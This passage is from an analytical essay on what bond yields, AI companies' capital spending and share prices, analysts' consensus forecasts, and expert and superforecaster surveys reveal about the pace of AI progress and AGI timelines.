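An event study measures how much beliefs change, not their level. Suppose a release lowers the 30-year yield by ten basis points because investors see less chance of extinction or abundance. The bond formula gives the same fall whether their probability of either outcome in the next 30 years dropped from 20% to 17.6% or from 50% to 48.5%. If Kung and Paron are right, the same fall could also mean that investors had become slightly more hopeful about growth.

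Repeated falls in yields are also hard to reconcile with correct prices, because changes in correct bond prices shouldn't be predictable, apart from a modest return for waiting and bearing risk. After a dozen releases at which yields had tended to fall, traders had a reason to buy bonds before the next one, and their buying should have weakened the pattern. Yet the estimates for good-news releases still pointed to falls in 2025. If the falls were predictable, investors noticed AI but still mispriced it. However, traders couldn't have known beforehand which releases would count as good news, and luck may explain part of the pattern. AI may also have surprised investors in the same direction several times.

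## What share prices, company investment and analysts' estimates imply

AI companies' share prices, their investment and analysts' estimates of their results are more directly related to AI progress than bond yields are, but people often conflate these three kinds of evidence. Share prices depend on the profits investors expect and on how heavily they discount future income, which also affects bonds. A company's spending on data centres depends on what its managers expect the data centres to earn. Analysts' estimates are explicit forecasts, so researchers can score them directly.

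### From spending to expected productivity

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most spending on AI infrastructure. Their capital spending, on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, rose from $155 billion in 2022 to about $380 billion in 2025. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) calculated how much more productive AI would have to become for spending on this scale to break even.

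They assume that the $155 billion the companies spent in 2022 was just enough to replace equipment that wore out. If equipment lasts four years, companies replace a quarter of it each year, so they must have owned about $620 billion of it (155/0.25). Spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion. About three quarters of that is their forecast for 2026 and 2027, including $1,090 billion for 2027, for which no company had issued formal guidance.

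In the model, a company buys equipment until the last dollar's worth earns only enough to cover wear and the 15% return that investors require. If productivity in the AI sector is multiplied by m, companies want m times as much equipment. They have to pay for one year's replacement of the old stock, then the expansion, then three years' replacement of the larger stock:

2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m].

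The solution is m ≈ 2.7. The required return drops out of the equation because it is the same before and after the boom. If spending in 2027 only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, m would still be 2.4.

In the model, AI accounts for about 3% of output before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 makes the whole economy about 5% larger by 2030. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a much smaller effect, estimating from the tasks AI could take over that it would raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points in ten years.

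Wachter and Wachter then allow for further booms, each as large as the first. They assume a 50% chance of one in 2029 and a separate 50% chance of one in 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI's share of the economy | Added output by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 8% | 5 points |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19% | 20 points |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 39% | 58 points |

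The probability-weighted average of these outcomes is about 26 points of added output, but only the first 5 come from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose a probability of 50% because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at that point. To show how uncertain people are, they cite a survey of AI researchers and a Metaculus median of about 2028 for AGI, though that looks like the crowd's date for weakly general AI. The range of 5 to 58 points therefore partly restates other people's forecasts.

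Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, calls the moderate scenario the most useful for decisions and treats the other two as tail scenarios. That is a sensible way to use the results, but it departs from the model, which gives a 75% chance of at least one further boom.

### Whether the companies could be wrong

The calculation measures what managers would have to believe for the spending to make sense. They could be wrong, as telecommunications companies were in the late 1990s when they laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers turned out to need. In slides about the paper, Wachter and Wachter accept that 2.7 is an upper limit on the true gain if managers are too optimistic or companies are overbuilding together.

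A race between companies could produce the same spending without anyone expecting a productivity boom. If five equal companies each expected to win the whole market, each would want five times its current capacity, even if AI never improved. Together they would build five times what customers needed. A company might also accept a poor return on its data centres because falling behind would endanger its existing business.

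Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company, assuming that the company expects to be the only survivor. The required productivity gain ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. The new calculation doesn't answer the objection, because it still attributes all of a company's expansion to better technology and none to customers the company hopes to take from rivals.

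Some evidence suggests that the demand is real. According to Kindig's *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion* (2026), Amazon's chief executive said that its cloud business would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027. Jessica Wachter writes in *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent these data centres, have fast-growing revenue. But they also spend investors' money, including the proceeds of Anthropic's listing, so some of the demand for data centres depends on the same optimism as the supply.

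Other errors could make the estimate too low or too high. Companies that want to protect a monopoly, or can't get enough chips and electricity, will invest less than their beliefs would justify. But Amazon added $20 billion to its spending plans to cover the rising cost of memory chips, and in the model, paying more for the same chips counts as buying more of them.

Even if the managers are right, their spending implies little about AGI in the 2030s. Equipment that wears out in four years has to pay for itself in about that time, and a company can stop buying if it becomes less hopeful in 2029. A manager who thinks AGI is impossible but expects good coding assistants to sell very well could approve the same budget as one who expects AGI in 2031.

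### Why AI shares can be expensive

Share prices reach further into the future, because a share is a claim on profits for as long as the company lasts. Wachter and Wachter use them to estimate how often AI booms will happen after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, so the dividend yield was 1.06%. If dividends grow at a steady rate,

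dividend yield = required return − growth.

If investors require a return of about 8% a year after inflation, dividends would have to grow by about 7% a year. If each boom multiplies productivity by 2.7, a 4% yearly chance of a boom gives roughly that growth.

This estimate is sensitive to the return investors require. If they required only 6% a year, the same price would imply growth of 5% and a 3% chance of a boom. The calculation also ignores share buybacks. If companies bought back 2% of their shares each year, dividends per share could grow by 7% while total dividends grew by only about 5%.

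Chen (2026) argues in *Hedging the Singularity* that AI shares in particular could be expensive even if investors don't expect to gain from AI, because people who fear losing their income to AI may buy the shares as insurance. Stakes in the private companies that would take over their work would be better insurance, but founders and early investors hold most of those stakes and some of the companies don't exist yet, so listed AI shares are the closest substitute.

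In Chen's main example, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity" that makes the economy 50% larger but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's spending falls by a quarter. With risk aversion of 4, the household then values an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much as before. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, which in the larger economy makes their dividends 3.2 times as large too. AI shares therefore pay the most when the household most needs the money, so the household will pay extra for them in advance.

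If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. At 0.1%, the figures are 10.4 and 9.8. The possibility of extinction reduces the premium on AI shares, because they can't insure investors against an event that kills them. If a singularity has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the figures for a 1% yearly chance fall to 20.5 and 12.0.

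The premium depends much more on who gains from AI than on how good AI becomes. If the 1% chance of a singularity, the 50% larger economy and the jump in AI dividends stay the same, but the household keeps its full share of the economy, Chen's equations give prices of 9.1 times dividends for AI shares and 8.8 for other shares. Both would be 9.5 with no chance of a singularity. The same forecast about the technology can therefore make AI shares almost three times as expensive as they would be with no chance of a singularity, or slightly cheaper. They can be cheaper because people who expect to be rich anyway don't value the extra dividends much.

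Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, offers the model as an illustration, and AI agents wrote most of the paper from his outline. He points out an error they left in a later part, on whether households would want to block AI development, but the error doesn't affect these prices. The model's price–dividend ratios are also far below the S&P 500's 94, so it might help explain why AI shares cost more than others but not why shares in general cost so much. The evidence that investors think this way is only suggestive. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but this would also have happened if investors simply expected technology companies to earn more.

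Expecting faster growth can also make investors demand a higher return, which lowers share prices. In Wachter and Wachter's model, with risk aversion of 3, once AI dominates the economy, the safe interest rate is about half a percentage point higher and the extra return on shares over that rate is about three points higher. If the required return rises from 8% to 11.5%, a profit expected in ten years is worth 27% less today.

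Competition makes single companies' shares even harder to interpret. Alphabet's shares fell 7% in July 2026, the day after it raised its planned spending for the year to as much as $205 billion. Barron's reports that five suppliers highly exposed to AI spending had returned 100% on average by late August, while the five big spenders had lost 3.6%. Investors evidently expected heavy spending on AI but doubted that the companies doing it would keep the profits. Fortune (2026) quotes Goldman Sachs analysts led by Ben Snider, who similarly thought it increasingly unlikely that all the market leaders would earn enough to reward their shareholders.

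Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, is an extreme case. In November 2026 it reported that revenue had doubled in a year, yet at $159.30 its shares cost only about 15 times its latest quarterly earnings, annualized. Investors may have doubted that demand would last, or feared competition from Google's chips and new limits on exports to China. Nvidia's chief executive had also resigned the week before. We can't tell from the price alone how much each of these concerns mattered.

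### Analysts' forecasts and what happened

Analysts' record is easier to judge. The table compares their average forecast (the consensus) with the outcome. It begins in 2024 because capital spending was flat in 2023, at about $150 billion. Most of the spending figures come from Kindig, an investor who owns Nvidia shares.

| What analysts forecast | Forecast 18 to 24 months before the year's end | Forecast about 12 months before | Outcome | Outcome above the 12-month forecast |
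|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, 2024 | – | $200 billion | Just over $250 billion | 25% |
| Capital spending, 2025 | – | $280 billion | $410 billion | 46% |
| Capital spending, 2026 | $314 billion | $527 billion | $733–799 billion expected | 39–52% |
| Nvidia's revenue, year to January 2027 | $245 billion | – | About $335 billion expected, without the first quarter | – |

The definitions vary, so the percentages are approximate. For 2026, the $733 billion is four companies' own guidance, while the $799 billion includes Oracle and relies on estimates for the second half of the year. The $314 billion forecast is calculated from Barton's *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle*, an undated note whose figures match late 2025. It put the consensus at $518 billion, 65% above its level at the start of the year. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025)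 also shows that the consensus was too low. At the start of both 2024 and 2025 it implied growth of roughly 20%, and spending grew by more than 50% in both years.

Analysts made the Nvidia forecast in mid-2025. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, and the company expects $130 billion in the following quarter, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*. Together, those two quarters would slightly exceed their forecast for the whole year.

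Kindig says that analysts had raised their forecast for this same fiscal year to $561.5 billion by August 2026, but that figure must be for the following year. To reach it this year, Nvidia would have needed more than $315 billion of revenue in the first two quarters combined, yet the $115.8 billion it made in the third quarter was a record. Even for the following year, $561.5 billion looks low. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia interim CEO insists it’s ‘business as usual’ after Jensen Huang’s departure* reports that Nvidia now expects revenue to grow by 75% that year, which would take it above $585 billion.

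These year-ahead errors have a different cause from the quarterly "beats" that make headlines. Analysts expected revenue of $54.9 billion for the quarter to October 2025, according to Kiplinger's *Nvidia Earnings* (2025), and Nvidia reported $57.0 billion, about 4% more. A year later it beat the consensus by 6%. Companies like to issue guidance they can exceed, and analysts tend to stay close to it. Before the second beat, Nvidia had guided to $108 billion and the consensus was $109.1 billion. This routine mostly explains a 5% miss a few weeks ahead, but a 40% miss a year ahead means analysts misjudged the demand for AI.

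### Whether the revisions were predictable

Revisions to a good spending forecast should be as unpredictable as revisions to a good probability estimate, but the consensus forecast for capital spending in 2026 kept rising. It went from $284 billion in September 2024 to $465 billion in October 2025 and $527 billion by December. In February 2026 it was $667 billion, according to Finviz's *AI Overdrive*, and by August it was about $799 billion.

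In August 2025, analysts quoted by Morningstar already thought the estimates for 2026 were probably too low. Spending by four companies had risen by $81 billion in 2024 and was on course to rise by $115 billion in 2025, yet the consensus allowed for a rise of only about $50 billion in 2026. That December, Goldman Sachs noted that the consensus had been too low two years running and said that, judging by past technology booms, spending in 2026 could exceed it by up to $200 billion. Adding the full $200 billion to the consensus gives $727 billion, close to the companies' later guidance. Raising the December consensus by 46%, the size of the previous year's miss, would have given $769 billion.

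Analysts' consensus was slow to adjust even after companies announced their plans. In early February 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta issued investment guidance with a combined midpoint of $505 billion, 36% above what analysts had expected. By 6 February, four companies' plans came to about $650 billion, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Three days later, Chalfin and Pugh raised their forecast for the top five to about $750 billion in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* (2026). Yet S&P Global (2026) reported a consensus of $622 billion in late April. Differences in definition may explain some of this gap. A consensus can also lag because analysts update their forecasts at different times, even if each forecast was sensible when it was made.

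Upward revisions were common before the AI boom too. Barron's studied more than a decade of forecasts for the five companies and found that analysts typically raised their first estimate of a year's capital spending by 33%. For fiscal 2027, the average increase had already reached 183%, and Alphabet's estimate had risen from $82 billion to $301 billion. This fits the idea that analysts underreact to news, but the comparison is biased because Barron's chose companies now known to have become enormous spenders, whose past spending was likely to have exceeded forecasts.

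The evidence for slow updating is fairly good, but it comes from a single boom. The errors for 2024, 2025 and 2026 share a cause, so they are much closer to one observation than to three. If spending had collapsed in 2026, the rule of adding last year's miss would have forecast badly.

### Whether share prices moved first

In 2025, investors seem to have expected analysts to raise their forecasts for AI companies. Goldman Sachs reports that the average share in its group of AI infrastructure companies had returned 44% that year by mid-December, while the consensus forecast of their earnings had risen by only 9%. Analysts raised their forecasts much more in 2026, at least for Nvidia's revenue and its customers' spending.

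But the figures would be the same if investors had merely become willing to pay more for each dollar of expected earnings, for example because they wanted insurance of the kind Chen describes. Prices also probably did not fully reflect the spending to come, since shares in the five suppliers in Barron's report had doubled by August, although analysts picked those companies that year and may have favoured recent winners. A better test would be to record price changes and forecast revisions for the same companies each month and check whether the price changes predicted the revisions.

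### From spending to AI progress

Analysts forecast revenue and spending, which AI's abilities affect only through demand. Spending can rise because more people use the same models, and it can fall while AI improves if engineers find ways to run models on fewer chips. The figures are also an imprecise measure of AI investment because, as Goldman Sachs points out, they include spending unrelated to AI and leave out private companies and those outside the United States. Forecasting every figure in the table correctly would therefore not show any skill at predicting when AGI will arrive.

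The errors do matter when someone cites the consensus as evidence that AI is about to slow down. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect spending to reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Growth has to slow at some point, because at 2026's rate of 79% a year, spending would exceed the current output of the American economy by 2033. But analysts have expected a sharp slowdown every year since 2024. In January 2026 Bank of America forecast that spending would grow only 15% in 2027, to $739 billion, and by August the consensus for that year had passed $900 billion.

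## Specialists compared with superforecasters and crowds

Analysts forecast what companies will spend on AI, which is only loosely related to what AI can do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters about AI's abilities in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and some of their forecasts can now be checked.

### The forecasts of 2022

The tournament had 169 participants and 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later happened.

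| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The domain experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Better language models contributed to all four outcomes, so the true ratio in the experts' favour is much closer to the ratio for a single outcome than to the roughly 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying all four ratios as if the outcomes were independent.

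Across all resolved questions, specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Domain experts made larger errors than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median domain expert 0.60 million.

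Specialists in both fields expected more progress than the generalists did, but they were more accurate in only one field. If specialists tend to expect a lot from their own subject, that would explain both results without their having any special insight into AI.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it didn't beat the trend line either. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which favoured such rules. The comparison also pools all subjects, so it doesn't show whether a trend line would have predicted the AI results.

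The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, so accuracy didn't show whose views on those risks to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. However, the accuracy scores came from 38 questions at most, and luck must account for some of the differences between people. If only a quarter of the variance in the scores came from skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as 0.2. The result is therefore better evidence against a strong link than against a modest one.

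### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

Several other sources also made forecasts about the olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. In early 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers known for their work on AI risk, bet on whether an AI could win gold by 2025. According to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano was therefore about as doubtful as the tournament's domain experts, but his estimate may still have been much higher than the superforecasters'.

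*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* treats the bet's stake as one "bit" of credibility, which a forecaster gains by giving the actual outcome twice the probability a rival gave it. By this measure, the domain experts gained 1.9 bits relative to the superforecasters.

Manifold's users had much more information when they set the prices available for comparison, because Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard in July 2024. Saved copies of Manifold's listings show the market at 82% in late May 2025 but only 45% on 12 July, a week before OpenAI announced a gold-standard result. A 45% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

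The forecast also depended on which Manifold market one looked at. In early June 2025, Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO* gave a 77% chance that the first gold would come that year. It linked to two other markets on almost the same event, priced at 58% and 45%. Different rules might justify some of the gap, but thin trading probably explains more of it. A commenter on the bet said he had moved the price of the main market from 58% to 40% himself.

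Metaculus users forecast stricter versions of the event. In October 2024, the median date for *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was July 2026. In March 2025, the median for *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* was 21 November 2025, with only 15 forecasters. Neither forecast looks unreasonable, but they were made two years or more after the tournament, so they don't show that Metaculus or Manifold would have beaten the tournament's participants in 2022.

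### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began a larger and more regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will run for three years. At its launch the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

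The panel's medians don't show the large variation in its forecasts. According to the white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of this variation comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If each expert's forecast of a date had a standard deviation of ten years, the pooled forecast would have a standard deviation of about fourteen years.

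The panel forecast when AGI would arrive in its April and May 2026 survey wave. AGI counts as having arrived only if more than half the panellists agree that it exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. The much-quoted median date of 2050 assumes that AGI does arrive before 2100. On the same assumption, the Forecasting Research Institute reports a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

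Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until around 2057. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median of 2047. The institute's post is slightly inconsistent about the definition. The main text requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote refers to the harder standard of top human performance.

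### Near-term forecasts and what happened

Nobody can score those dates yet, but the same wave included a forecast of METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by the time skilled people need, that an AI model has an 80% chance of completing. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, having the model attempt the same tasks, and fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed.

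When the survey opened on 20 April, METR's record time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's median forecast and made up most of the increase that experts and superforecasters expected by the end of the year.

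The panel also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Compared with the panel's forecasts for 2026, these dates imply an abrupt slowdown. The experts expected the horizon to double about every seven months until the end of 2026, when it would reach 3.4 hours, but their 2030 date implies that it would then double only every two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' date implies a doubling every 10 to 20 months. Progress may slow, but financial analysts forecast a similar slowdown in AI spending three years in a row and were wrong each time.

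Experts' forecasts were further off on a coding benchmark. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. OpenAI had released the model nine days before the survey closed.

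A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems. When the survey began, four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three, so GPT-5.2's score of five was a smaller advance than it appears in percentage terms. Five correct answers out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate between about 12% and 62%. The forecast was still too low under the question's rules, but a 15-problem set is a poor measure of how much AI had improved.

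Superforecasters were the most optimistic group about one kind of AI progress, progress at forecasting. In the wave published in February 2026, they expected AI to beat their score on ForecastBench by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's summary made them sound more optimistic than the full report did. By July the institute had concluded that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, as described in the comparison with market prices. De Neufville, who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, now considers them close in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

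Here the superforecasters were the specialists, and again the specialists expected the fastest progress in their own field. Unlike the climate experts, they seem to have been right, or even too cautious.

### How the two groups have converged

The large disagreement of 2022 has mostly disappeared. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panellists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap halved in nine months.

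In the next wave, the median superforecaster was more worried than the median expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and experts 62%, that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

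Two days after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models, so a forecaster who correctly predicted that the government would intervene within weeks would have received no credit.

Expert and superforecaster forecasts have converged, so the choice between the two groups matters less than it did in 2022. Both groups read the same news and can see each other's published forecasts, so the convergence doesn't mean that either is right.

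### A vote share reported as a probability

The panel's first release, in November 2025, wrongly reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days. The survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by a blogger writing as titotal, sets out why an expert's forecast of a scenario's vote share can't be treated as the probability she gives it of winning. Suppose one expert is sure that progress will be so ambiguous that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid" and most of the rest for "moderate". She answers 23%, although she thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning. Another expert thinks there is a 25% chance of progress so fast that nearly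 everyone will vote for "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. The average vote share she expects is also about 23%, but the share she thinks most likely is zero, and the question doesn't say which to give.

Within weeks, the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the researchers had defended the original reading, arguing that a panel's expected vote can stand in for a probability when nobody can settle the question objectively. That works only if respondents understand the question that way. The 2026 AGI question also depends on a panel vote, but it avoids the error because respondents estimate the probability of a majority and the year it would form.

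The scenarios also offered no option below "slow", which already had AI doing half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Anyone who expected less progress had to choose "slow", so the shares can't show how many people expected AI to stall.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed much larger numbers of AI researchers. In 2016 their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061, and in 2022 it was 2059, according to a team's notes that Hadshar reproduces. The next survey, of 2,778 researchers, came little more than a year later, after ChatGPT's release, and gave 2047. The date moved twelve years between those last two surveys, after moving only two in the previous six years. The researchers had spent those six years closer to the technology than almost anyone, so the jump suggests that most of them had not forecast its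 progress very carefully.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. The second form tends to produce later dates. Someone who answers 2047 to the first form should answer 50% when asked about 2047, but people who haven't worked out a full forecast may not be consistent. Sarma and colleagues describe framing effects of ten to fifteen years, as large as the whole change between the last two surveys.

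A survey of thousands is not much better than a survey of hundreds, because more respondents reduce the random error in the median but not any error that the question causes in everybody's answer.

### Growth if AI advances rapidly

A forecast that AI will transform the economy combines a forecast about AI with one about economics. To separate them, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, asked people for two forecasts of American growth. One took everything into account, and the other assumed rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The AI experts in the table work at AI companies and policy institutes, and all figures are medians.

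| Group | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even assuming something like AGI arrives by 2030, no group gave a median forecast near the 30% growth that Chow and colleagues call transformative. The economists put the chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s at about one in ten. The AI experts' equivalent figure was 9.3%, and some of them forecast growth well above 10%. LEAP's experts gave a similar answer in summer 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, their median forecast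 for growth in advanced economies in 2050 was 5%.

These forecasts help explain why bond yields are so uninformative about AGI. Chow and colleagues estimate that an increase in expected growth from 2.5% to 3.5% would add only half a percentage point to long-term real rates. Investors who agreed with the economists could therefore be certain that AGI was coming and still pay almost the same price for a bond.

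Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will come. On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance and expected 3.5% growth if it happened. By a rough calculation, raising the 14% to 50% would add about 0.4 percentage points to expected growth in the late 2040s. Keeping it at 14% but raising growth in the rapid scenario to 10% would add about 0.9 points. Someone forecasting growth will therefore learn more from asking why economists expect 3.5% than from refining the date of AGI.

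Economists have a strong argument for forecasting modest growth, since electricity and computers took decades to spread and never raised growth for long. But neither could do research or replace most workers. If the rapid scenario happened, past technologies would be a doubtful guide, and nobody has a track record of forecasting growth under those conditions.

### Forecasters who expected faster progress

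The AI Futures Project has long expected faster progress than any of these panels. Its members' forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be scored yet, but some of their shorter-term forecasts can. Around the start of 2025, they took part in a survey run by the website AI Digest, in which 413 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025.

The entrants were not typical of AI experts and tended to expect AGI soon. Epoch AI found that their median forecasts were mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. This is a good result compared with that of LEAP's experts, whose median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was far too low, but the two groups forecast different benchmarks in different years.

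According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st. Daniel Kokotajlo, who came 41st, answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model and ranked 8th among the 138 people who answered that early. The chance of three people drawn at random all finishing in the top tenth is about one in a thousand. This figure overstates the evidence, because the three work together and share a view of AI, and the count covers only staff who chose to put their names to their forecasts.

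Compared with other entrants, they did especially well on Cybench, a test of hacking skills on which AI improved faster than the crowd expected, and on public concern about AI, which grew more slowly than the crowd expected. So they weren't simply making higher forecasts on every question. Their worst results came from expecting too much progress. One of the three did worst on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and the other two did worst on RE-Bench, which tests whether AI can do the engineering work of AI research.

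The misses on RE-Bench matter because the *AI 2027* scenario depends on AI taking over AI research, which turns steady progress into explosive progress. These forecasters have shown skill at predicting AI progress a year ahead, but they were too optimistic about the ability on which their early dates most depend. They moved their dates earlier again during 2026, but no result has yet tested whether automated research would speed up progress as much as they expect.

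### Why the dates differ

The 2022 tournament allows an unusually direct comparison between groups because one of its questions was very close to Metaculus's question on general AI. Both questions included a two-hour conversation with judges, exam questions and programming problems, but the tournament replaced the model car with *Montezuma's Revenge*. At the end of October 2022, the median date was 2040 on Metaculus, 2046 among the tournament's experts and 2060 among its superforecasters. The medians differed by up to 20 years depending on who answered, even though the forecasts were from the same time and most of the definition was the same.

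Definitions made an even larger difference. Hadshar reports that the same tournament's superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 there would be AI that can cheaply replace all human labour or transforms the world as much as that would. For transformative AI, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, they gave 3.8%. Experts gave 45.5%, 25% and 16% respectively. Some of the difference may come from who responded and from the lack of rewards in the later survey, but the extra twenty years should have raised the figures.

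The groups described as experts also differed. Between five and nine AI domain experts answered the tournament's AGI questions. Five of them gave a median probability of 25% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year this century, compared with 5% among the 23 domain experts who answered the same question in the later survey. The experts of 2022 had joined a tournament about human extinction, while LEAP recruited widely among economists, computer scientists and policy researchers. This difference in recruitment could explain why the experts' median date hardly moved between 2022 and 2026 while everyone else's became earlier.

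Few of the people invited to such surveys take part. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and less cited than those who didn't. Reweighting them by experience and region barely changed the results, but reweighting can't correct for opinions that researchers don't observe. For example, people who think AI is overrated may not want to spend eight hours on a survey about it, and engineers who expect AGI next year may be too busy.

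LEAP's early waves found almost no systematic difference between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons between professions, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. This weakens the case that people at AI companies forecast fast progress because they have a financial interest in it. However, only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the comparisons could have missed a difference confined to those companies.

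A lack of reward for accuracy probably matters more. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour and offered prizes for the best explanations, and they paid superforecasters $60 an hour. Nobody could earn more by being right about 2050. Superforecasters have a reputation to protect, but they built it on questions that settle within a year or so. On such questions it is usually safe to assume that little will change, and that habit may have made their AI forecasts in 2022 less accurate.

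### How many tests there have been

The resolved forecasts look more numerous than they are. For n results that all have a correlation of r with each other, the effective number of independent results is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

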